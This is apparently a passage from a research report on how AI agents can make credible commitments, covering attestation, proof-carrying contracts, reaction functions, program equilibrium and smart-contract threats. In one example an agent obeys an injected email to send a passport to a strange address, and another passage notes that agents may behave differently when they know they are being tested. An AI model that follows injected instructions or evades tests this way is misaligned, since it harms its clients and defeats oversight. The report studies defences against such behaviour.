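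Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which need attestation of their own. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that gives the customer separate reports from the main processor and the graphics processor. The graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between the two processors.

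Attestation adds much less computational overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting traffic at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. But attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's maker, which a zero-knowledge proof does not. Any conclusion from an attestation report also assumes that the hardware isolates the program.

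### Knowing the program and knowing what it will do

A buyer can read a ten-line program that sends a file whenever a payment arrives and know what it will do. Agents that read each other's code before acting rely on this. Attestation doesn't let a buyer predict a language model's behavior in the same way. Suppose a seller's agent consists of a model and an instruction to deliver every paid order. The buyer can use the attested hash to check that the model and the instruction are the approved ones, but whether the agent delivers a particular order depends on the messages it has read since it started and on billions of weights that nobody can read as rules.

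Tests can narrow this gap. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists systems that use trusted hardware to certify how a model performed on tests of accuracy, fairness or safety. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards a similar certificate without trusted hardware, by proving that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. Its proofs cover selected operations for a 512-token input, and take from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Both kinds of certificate describe behaviour only on the test inputs, so a seller's agent that delivered 990 of 1,000 small test orders may still keep the money from a large one.

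Attestation also helps a buyer that runs a copy of the seller's software to predict what the seller will do, because matching hashes show that the copy is the same program that will act. It does not stop the seller from recognising when it is being tested.

### Commitments to forget

Trusted hardware also allows commitments about information. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) examines what agents could gain by committing to forget. Game theory usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and ordinary software could keep a hidden copy. A program in trusted hardware could use a piece of information and then delete it, and the other parties could use attestation to check that the running program is one that deletes the information. The paper models this as a pill that erases chosen memories, which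 a player takes in front of the others.

They apply it first to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it. If sellers therefore refuse inspection, buyers will pay only for average quality, and the sellers of good information leave the market. With a commitment to forget, the buyer can pay into escrow before inspecting. If the buyer likes the information, the seller keeps the money. If not, the buyer forgets the information and gets the money back. The buyer can also require the seller to forget the information, so that the seller cannot sell it again.

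In another example, forgetting replaces a promise about prices. A seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one unit each day and values it at *v*, which the seller knows only to lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the seller remembers the first day, a purchase tells it that *v* is high, and it raises the price. Customers anticipate this and hold back. In equilibrium, the seller charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers with *v* of at least 0.6 buy. They face a price of 0.6 on the second day, while those who waited face 0.3 again. The seller expects to earn

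0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

A seller that forgets the customer overnight has no reason to change its price, so it charges 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers buy each day, and the seller expects to earn 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The customer's expected benefit, value minus price over the two days, falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss slightly larger than the seller's gain.

Forgetting can also strengthen a bargaining position. A carpet seller asks $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each would normally wait for the other to give in. If the buyer visibly keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling, waiting no longer wears the buyer down, and the seller accepts $4,000 in the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct. Schlegel and Sun did not test these theoretical results on a working system.

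### Proof-carrying contracts

A client that hires another company's agent usually cannot inspect it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a framework called PC2 that lets the agent take any action it can prove is within the contract, so the client does not need to inspect the agent or predict what it will do.

The parties first sign a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must always hold, a goal that triggers payment, and other ways the contract can end, such as a deadline with a refund. The agent then works inside a program called the Airlock and can act only through the tools the contract lists, such as one that books hotels. The Airlock's code is open, and anyone may host the program. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to check which version is running. The Airlock also holds any money or documents the contract places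 in its custody.

With each tool call, the agent supplies a proof that the clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever the outcome. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is correct. If it isn't, the agent receives an error message and can try again. The agent has the harder job, because finding a proof may take a long search and checking one is routine. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a method from 1997 in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

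The Airlock builds the statement from the clauses and a model of what the tool can do. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input *i* from state *s* can pass through or end in state *s′*. The agent may see only part of the current state. For every state *s* that satisfies *C* and matches what the agent sees, the agent must prove two things:

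- *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds for at least one *s′*.
- *C*(*s′*) holds for every *s′* for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds.

Without the first condition, the agent could use a tool in a situation the model does not cover. The second condition would then hold trivially, because there would be no outcomes to check.

Prices and messages can change while the agent looks for a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock keeps running a control routine, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request specifies how many times this routine may run before the call, and the proof has to cover every state that could arise in that time.

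### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the passport and an escrow of 300 euros, which goes to the agency if the job succeeds and is separate from the travel budget. The contract has these clauses:

- Bookings, including fees, may not exceed 2,000 euros in total.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
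- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an "expert", here a model and prompt that both parties fix at signing and whose verdict counts as true.

The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent requests one and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first rating. The agent then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books the first night for 900 euros.

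For that booking, the agent had to prove that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, since under the tool's model a booking never adds more than the amount the agent names. This leaves 1,100 euros for the other two nights. Bookings of 600 and 500 euros would pass, but after the 600-euro booking, the Airlock would reject one of 501 euros. PC2 lets the agent decide how to split the budget, whereas a conventional permission rule might have capped each night at a third of it, about 667 euros, and blocked the first booking even though the whole trip could stay within 2,000.

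Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to send it, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address does not belong to the consulate. It can do this without recognising the email as an attack.

To collect the 300 euros, the agent must prove that all three nights are booked and that the consulate has granted the visa. Its first attempt fails because the visa is still pending. After the visa arrives, the proof succeeds and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the 300 euros to the family. The refund covers only the escrow, so a family whose visa is refused after the agent has booked the hotels may still owe up to 2,000 euros.

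Under ERC-8183, an evaluator would decide whether the agency had earned its money. The travel contract uses a proof instead, though the hotel ratings still depend on the expert's opinion.

### What the theorems guarantee and assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. At the outset, it also checks a proof that the control routine never breaks them. Each call by the agent has an accepted proof that covers all its possible outcomes. Every step therefore starts and ends in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the next step starts from that end state. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's aims, so the result also holds for an agent that is malicious or has been misled by an email.

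A further theorem covers how a contract like the family's ends. The contract may never start if its starting conditions are not met. Once started, it can close through settlement, which requires the goal to be met, or through termination, which requires a reason specified in the contract. If the contract has a deadline, one of these procedures must begin by then. The theorem does not guarantee that a bank completes the transfer or that the agent finishes the trip. An agency that stops working forgoes the 300 euros it would have earned but loses no deposit.

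The guarantees rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound checking** | The checker accepts only valid proofs | It never accepts a proof that 900 + 1,200 is at most 2,000 |
| **Coverage** | Each tool's model includes everything that using the tool can do to the records | A booking never raises the recorded total by more than the amount named |
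| **Initialisation and control** | The Airlock's own routine starts the contract within the clauses and keeps it there | The routine ends the contract before the 30 days run out |
| **Execution integrity** | The Airlock runs exactly as specified | It carries out the booking the agent proved safe, with the same amount |
| **Fidelity** | The records remain a true description of the world | The hotels charge no more than the recorded total |
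| **Adequacy** | If the records satisfy the clauses, the parties have the protection they specified | A recorded total within 2,000 euros means the family owes no more than that |
| **Isolation** | The agent can act only through calls that the Airlock carries out | The agency's agent cannot contact a hotel or the consulate directly |

The first four are enough to show that the contract's records always satisfy the clauses. Fidelity and adequacy extend the result from the records to the world, and isolation extends it to every agent. With isolation, the tool models must account for the effects of hotels, banks and the passage of time, but not for anything the agent might do by other means. The proposal is to isolate the agent by running it in a sandbox with no network access, except to the company that runs its model if the contract permits that. Trusted hardware can help protect the Airlock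 and show the parties which version is running, but they then also rely on the chip's maker.

Coverage and fidelity take the most work because they depend on outside services. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest building contracts from reusable modules that come with their own proofs. Their payment module records every payment instruction in a protected register before sending it, because the payment company may charge the account before any confirmation comes back. If the module recorded payments only after confirmation, the register could understate what the client owes. Even so, the module can bound the client's costs only if the payment company respects the limit in each instruction, and no proof about the Airlock can establish that it will.

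Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but they report no tests of how well PC2 works in practice. An agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act, even when the action is safe, and no general method can decide every statement that a contract might require. If a clause misstates what the parties want, the Airlock still enforces it as strictly as any other. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper. The published theorems therefore do not cover the case needed to solve the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents' commitments depend on each other.

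## Contracts that depend on what the other party does

In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't secure mutual cooperation, even if it is perfectly credible, because the other player does better by defecting. A contract that commits a player to cooperate only if the other does removes that incentive.

This works when only one player has such a contract and the other just picks a move. If both players deploy the same conditional contract, each contract's move depends on a move the other has not yet made.

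### The circularity in "I will if you will"

Suppose two contracts each cooperate if and only if the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these rules, so the rules don't determine the outcome. Other pairs of rules allow no outcome. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai et al. (2010) point out that if one player commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of moves honours both commitments. They also describe two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, which would require each price to be $50 below the other.

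In software, the same problem can appear as a program that never finishes. If each contract works out its move by first running the other contract, neither reaches an answer.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) have each player submit a reaction function, a binding rule that states what it will do for each possible action of the others. An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point, meaning each player's action is the one its own rule prescribes in reply to the others' actions. A separate program looks for these fixed points, which avoids the endless loop.

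In a game with two actions, a rule specifies one reply to cooperation and one to defection, so there are four possible reaction functions: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, and do the opposite. The table gives the payoffs at the fixed points of every pair of these functions in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report.

| | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other matches | Other does the opposite |
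|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Match** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 | None |
| **Do the opposite** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | None | 5, 0 or 0, 5 |

When both players match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are fixed points. If one cooperated and the other defected, both would break their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player values a pair of rules by the fixed point it likes best and ranks having no fixed point below everything else. Two matching players therefore each expect 3 points.

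The column headed "Other matches" shows what a player could get by switching to another rule. Always cooperating also earns 3, always defecting earns 1, and doing the opposite leaves no fixed point. Neither player can gain by switching, so it is an equilibrium for both to match. Checking every rule would take a long time in larger games, but Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that it is enough to test the constant rules. If a complicated rule led to a better fixed point, the player could reach the same point by always taking the action that rule takes there.

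Both players matching is also the only equilibrium that produces mutual cooperation. In every other pair of rules that gives each player 3 points, at least one player always cooperates, so its opponent could earn 5 by always defecting.

### What happens if players doubt the better outcome

The equilibrium depends on the players expecting mutual cooperation when their rules equally allow mutual defection. Let *b* be the probability that a player assigns to mutual cooperation in that case. Matching a player who also matches is then worth 3*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 2*b*, while always cooperating against that player is worth 3. For any *b* below 1, always cooperating is the better choice, but the other player then does better by defecting. If both players expected mutual defection whenever their rules allowed either outcome, the only equilibrium would be for both always to defect.

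A contract can remove the doubt by stating in advance which fixed point it will select. Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention such a selection rule as an alternative to their assumption. Players can easily agree on a rule in the prisoner's dilemma, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Agreement is harder when they disagree about which fixed point is better. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. If both commit to matching the other's choice, meeting at either place is a fixed point. Gudmundsson and Hougaard do not count such a pair of commitments as an equilibrium.

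### Safe reaction functions

A player may also worry about how its rule will fare if it has misjudged its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a reaction function safe if every reply it prescribes gives the player at least as much as it could have guaranteed itself with a single fixed action. A safe rule must defect against a defector, because cooperating would earn 0, but it may cooperate or defect against a cooperator. Matching and always defecting are therefore safe, while always cooperating and doing the opposite are unsafe because they can earn 0, as their rows in the table show.

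Matching thus protects a player as well as always defecting does, while also giving them a chance of 3 points. The result extends to other games. If it is a Nash equilibrium of the original game for everyone to take a safe action, then an equilibrium in safe reaction functions exists. Whenever such equilibria exist, at least one has an efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

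Gudmundsson and Hougaard give an example of a game with two players and three actions that has no equilibrium in safe reaction functions. Their broadest result for two players, which also uses unsafe rules, is that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could have guaranteed itself. Each player promises its part of the outcome and commits to hurting the other as much as possible if the other deviates, no matter how much it loses by doing so. A player can also use such a commitment as a threat to extract concessions.

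### Three steps with deposits

Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch how to run a reaction-function game on a blockchain when the actions are investments. Each player deploys a contract that contains its reaction function and places a deposit in escrow, which caps what it can be made to invest. A coordinating contract then takes three steps:

1. It collects the commitments and deposits.
2. It computes a fixed point of the reaction functions.
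3. It makes the investments and returns whatever is left of the deposits.

Here the players deposit the money to be invested, whereas the parties to an escrow contract for a sale deposit money that they forfeit if they breach. The coordinating contract already holds the money when it computes the outcome, so no player can back out and nobody has to judge whether a breach occurred. This works only for actions that the contract can carry out itself. If cooperation means delivering a file or doing a job, the players need a penalty and some evidence of what happened.

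Finding the fixed point is the main practical difficulty. Ten players who can each invest between 0 and 10 coins have about 26 billion possible combinations. The search is much easier if every reaction function is monotone, meaning no player invests less when the others invest more. The program can then start with everyone investing the maximum and apply the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. It stops at the fixed point with the highest investments.

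### Matching the average in a public-goods game

In a public-goods game, each player's investment benefits everyone but costs the investor more than they get back from it. Suppose four agents can each invest up to 10 coins in a shared dataset, and every coin invested is worth half a coin to each of them. If all invest 10, each gains 20 and pays 10, for a profit of 10. An agent that invests nothing while the other three invest 10 makes a profit of 15. Without commitments, each agent does best by investing nothing, so all end up with a profit of 0.

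Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each agent commit to investing the average of what the others invest, rounded down to a whole number. If all four agents do so, investing 10 each is a fixed point. If one agent instead commits to investing nothing, the average for each of the others falls to 20/3, so they each invest 6. The program keeps applying the rules, and their investments fall to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. The free rider makes no profit, when it could have made 10.

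Rounding up would be more generous but would reward a player for investing slightly less than the rest. An agent that always invested 8 would make a profit of 11, because the others would round their average of 28/3 up to 10. If they rounded down, they would follow the agent to 8, and its profit would be 8. Rounding down is also safe whatever the size of the benefit, while rounding up can leave a player worse off than if it had invested nothing.

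Gudmundsson and Hougaard derive rules based on the average from two requirements. A player should do at least as well with its rule as it would by adopting whatever rule the others share, and it should react the same way to situations that are equivalent for its own payoffs. The recommended rule isn't always the most profitable choice, since a player facing unconditional contributors would earn more by free riding. The support for it is theoretical, apart from a simulation in which a population of rules evolved towards similar rules.

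In games where the smallest contribution determines everyone's benefit, the same requirements lead to matching the minimum. In laboratory experiments, people often fail to reach the best outcome in these games because each fears that someone else will contribute little. A player committed to matching the minimum avoids that risk.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing a move. Each player's commitment can therefore depend on the text of the other's. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

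In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each earns 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1. Neither program has to run the other, so they avoid an endless loop of simulating each other. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

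The method extends to any finite game. Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the texts match, and otherwise helps punish the player whose text differs. Tennenholtz proves that this can support any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to hold its payoff down. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar, long-known result about repeated games.

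Requiring two programs to match exactly makes cooperation fragile. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), the game theorist notes that both programs would defect if one had an extra space or stated the same rule in the opposite order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). Two companies that wrote their agents separately would need to agree on every character of the source code. Gudmundsson and Hougaard add that such a program defects even against one that always cooperates. Their reaction functions depend only on actions, so differences in wording don't matter, and a player in a two-action game has four rules to consider, compared with an unlimited number of programs for Tennenholtz's players.

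### Repair by simulation

A program can ignore differences in wording by running the other program and observing what it does. To avoid an endless loop of mutual simulation, the program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move.

Suppose ε is 5% and agents A and B both use this program. A usually simulates B, the simulated B usually simulates A, and so on, but each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain contains 20 programs on average, counting the original A. The last one cooperates and each earlier program copies the move it observed, so A cooperates. The same happens when B runs, so both agents always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, A cooperates 5% of the time, and the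 defector earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. That is slightly more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection but much less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here, the simulated move takes the place of the last move. The design fails if a program can tell that it is being simulated, and the same is true when a buyer tests a copy of a seller.

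With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit. If ε is 5%, each program would simulate both others 95% of the time, so every run would start 1.9 more on average. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this may not reveal which player to punish. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have been punishing player 3.

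Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the players with one or more numbers removed from the start of the list, so the simulated programs have lower counts and the process must end. The program also receives a history of several simulated rounds, which it can use to identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues show that, with a shared list, these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its punishment payoff. They also prove that without one, programs based on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

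### Repair by proof

A program can also look for a proof of what its opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

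Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the search allows long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate, which seems circular. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the theorem to explain an earlier program of this kind. Let *P* be the statement that both copies cooperate.

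1. If a short enough proof of *P* exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
2. The copies' proof system can establish step 1, so it can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both copies find it and cooperate.

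If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. An opponent that defects earns at most 1 point, so two copies of DupocBot form a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues, who have formalised their framework in Lean, also show that always defecting remains an equilibrium, so programs that read code make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

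Proofs are hard to apply to realistic agents. Lin and colleagues note that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, which is partly why they prefer simulation. Lin and colleagues instead write agents' strategies as readable code and let a language model interpret the opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit programs that read one another's code. A language model's interpretation of a program is only approximate, so it lacks DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation.

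Owners who choose different repairs can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that Oesterheld's simulation program and several programs based on proofs cooperate with each other. But nobody has settled how tolerant a program should be, for example toward one that cooperates 95% of the time. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition in game theory.

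### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues describe commitments more abstractly, as devices that players choose before the game, such as programs, advertisements or lawyers with fixed instructions. Each device responds to the other player's device rather than to the action that device produces. A table known in advance gives both players' actions for every possible pair of devices, so circularity cannot arise.

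The retailers can repair their advertisements this way. Each advertisement must name a posted price and a rule for responding to the other's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. The advertisements no longer contradict each other because the promises refer to posted prices rather than final selling prices.

In another example, a divorcing couple faces the prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. Either spouse may also go without a lawyer and choose to cooperate or defect, but the other side's lawyer cannot see which. With the payoffs used above, if one spouse hires a flexible lawyer, the other earns 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by doing anything else. Hiring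 a flexible lawyer also does at least as well as the alternatives against every other choice, so it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire one.

Under the commitment folk theorem, every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every feasible and individually rational payoff. Each player can still play without a commitment. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, it allows payoffs from strategies that the players coordinate by a joint random draw.

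Another of their games shows why the joint draw matters. If both players fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, both get nothing. The game is played only once, so the players can't take turns, but a joint draw that picks one of them to fight with equal probability gives each 5 on average. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, and the best equal payoff they can reach is 3.125 on average.

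With Kalai and colleagues' devices, each player submits a description of the joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans agree, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Player 1 fights if the result is below 0.5, and player 2 fights otherwise. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the odds. If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback actions, which here means fighting. A player that departs from the plan can therefore expect a payoff of at most 2.

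Each player must choose its number without seeing the other's. Otherwise, on a public blockchain, the player who submitted second could pick the winner. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealing such choices cryptographically. A hash commitment would do this, provided that a player who refused to reveal its number lost a deposit.

The theorem shows which outcomes commitment devices could support in principle. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice, and leave open who would supply them.

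### Disclosing private information on conditions

The results so far assume that players know one another's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds private information and lets a device control whether it is disclosed. Disclosure must be verifiable, so a player can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

The paper's main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 offers a division, and the countries fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 considers the two equally likely. Offering country 2 a share of 0.6 would satisfy either type, but country 1 expects more from offering 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. A strong country 2 therefore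 fights, with an expected outcome of 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for country 1. A peaceful split, with 0.3 for country 1 and 0.7 for country 2, would have made each 0.1 better off.

A strong country 2 could admit inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.6 and attack the weak point, leaving country 2 worse off than if it had fought. With a conditional device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device has committed to offering a strong opponent 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. Peace then becomes an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI systems to face similar problems if they can prove something about themselves only by revealing their source code or whole neural network, which might also show others how to exploit them.

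A folk theorem for these games shows that the equilibrium payoffs are the feasible ones that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. To avoid circularity, each device discloses information only to players whose devices match the agreed ones. If one player deviates, the others still share information among themselves and use it to punish that player, but disclose nothing to it.

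Conditional disclosure is unnecessary if a player can reveal only the relevant fact. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so whenever it was strong, and the other side could infer from silence that it was weak. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for this kind of selective disclosure, but they work only for facts that the prover can express as a calculation on data the other side trusts.

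DiGiovanni and Clifton also replace exact matching with programs that simulate one another. These programs sometimes disclose information or cooperate unconditionally to avoid an endless loop, so a deviator can exploit them slightly. They also cut some simulations short and may occasionally punish a player who would have cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their results as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say current systems lack the necessary abilities.

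### Too many equilibria

Folk theorems show that many agreements can hold, but they do not identify the one that players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents A and B could use devices that toss a joint coin. On heads both cooperate, and on tails A defects while B cooperates. A expects 4 points and B expects 1.5, still more than the 1 point B would get from mutual defection. A mirror-image plan gives B 4 points and A 1.5. Both plans are equilibria, as are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If each agent's device accepts only the plan that favours that agent, the plans do not match, so both agents defect and get 1 point each.

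Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which an office has many possible contracts and the sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the two to agree on a contract by talking first. Talking can help here, unlike in the original prisoner's dilemma, because once two players expect to sign the same contract, neither gains by signing a different one. Talking does not settle whether A or B should get the 4 points.

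With more players, reaction functions can support more outcomes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that they can support every outcome of a game, including outcomes that are bad for everyone, if there are at least four players, or three players who each have at least three actions. The players can choose reaction functions such that no player can produce a different fixed point by changing only its own. The result assumes that players would rather accept any outcome than have no fixed point, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard call the construction highly artificial. Requiring safe reaction functions excludes outcomes that give a player less than it could have guaranteed itself.

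That requirement still leaves room for conflict over the gains from cooperation. In the investment games, the players are in identical positions and all prefer equal investments to be higher, so a rule such as matching the average is an obvious choice. A and B have no such common interest when choosing between their coin-toss plans. If one agent can deploy an irrevocable contract before the other commits, it may be able to choose for both.

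## Threats and contracts written to exploit other contracts

A device that binds an agent to a promise can also bind it to a threat. Many threats between self-interested agents are not credible, because carrying them out would hurt the agent that made them. A contract makes such a threat credible by removing the option of backing down, or by making backing down worse for the agent than following through.

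### How a threat moves the gains from trade

Suppose a seller agent can produce a dataset for 20 euros, and a buyer agent values it at 100 euros. The buyer makes one offer, of either 30 or 90 euros, and the seller accepts or refuses it. The first number in each cell is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's.

| | Seller accepts | Seller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer offers 30** | 70, 10 | 0, 0 |
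| **Buyer offers 90** | 10, 70 | 0, 0 |

The seller does better by accepting either offer than by refusing it. The buyer can work this out, so it offers 30 and keeps 70 of the 80 euros that the trade creates. The seller may announce that it will refuse anything below 90, but the buyer has no reason to believe it.

Now suppose that, before the offer, the seller deposits 15 euros in a smart contract that destroys the money if the seller accepts less than 90. Accepting 30 would leave the seller 5 euros worse off than refusing. The buyer sees the contract and offers 90, since a gain of 10 is better than nothing. The seller earns 70 and gets its deposit back. The contract has moved 60 euros from the buyer to the seller without making the trade more valuable.

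The threatened act can be much worse for the contract's owner than a lost sale. *Stackelberg Attacks* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a player who wants another player's coin and can set off a doomsday machine that would destroy them both. Without a contract, the other player keeps the coin because the threat is not credible. If the first player commits to a contract that sets off the machine unless the coin arrives, the other player hands it over, and the machine never goes off.

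### Contracts as moves in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats the choice of a contract as a move in the game. It represents a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player and each end point lists everyone's payoffs. Without contracts, the players can solve the game by working backwards from the end points, as the buyer did when it predicted that the seller would accept 30.

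A player that can deploy a contract gets an extra move at the start of the game tree, which it uses to remove some of its own later options. Everyone then plays the game that remains. Contracts that remove the same options count as the same contract, even if their code differs. A contract must leave at least one option wherever the player has to choose, and it must remove the same options in situations the player cannot tell apart.

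In the dataset sale, the seller can respond to each offer in two ways. A contract can keep both responses or remove either one, which gives three possibilities for each offer and nine contracts in all. Removing only the option to accept 30 earns the seller 70. One of the nine removes nothing, which is why Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach say that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage.

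With one contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits to a strategy before its rival responds. With two contracts, the first can depend on the terms of the second. The leader commits to a reply to every strategy the follower might choose, and can punish the follower for choosing one the leader doesn't want. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's contract resembles one of Gudmundsson and Hougaard's reaction functions, except that the follower sees it before committing.

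### The difficulty of computing a reply

Without contracts, the time needed to solve a game tree grows in proportion to its size. A contract move creates a copy of the game for every possible cut. A player with 20 separate two-way choices has 3²⁰ possible contracts, or about 3.5 billion, and a second player's contract can depend on the first player's.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, even if every player can see every earlier move. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. No known method solves all of those problems in a practical amount of time.

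The proof builds games whose solution would also solve a difficult puzzle. In the simplest version, the first player uses a contract to assign one of three colours to every point in a network. If two linked points have the same colour, later players can use their own contracts to force a bad outcome on the first player. So the first player gets a good payoff only if the network can be coloured with no two linked points matching, which is hard to determine for a large network.

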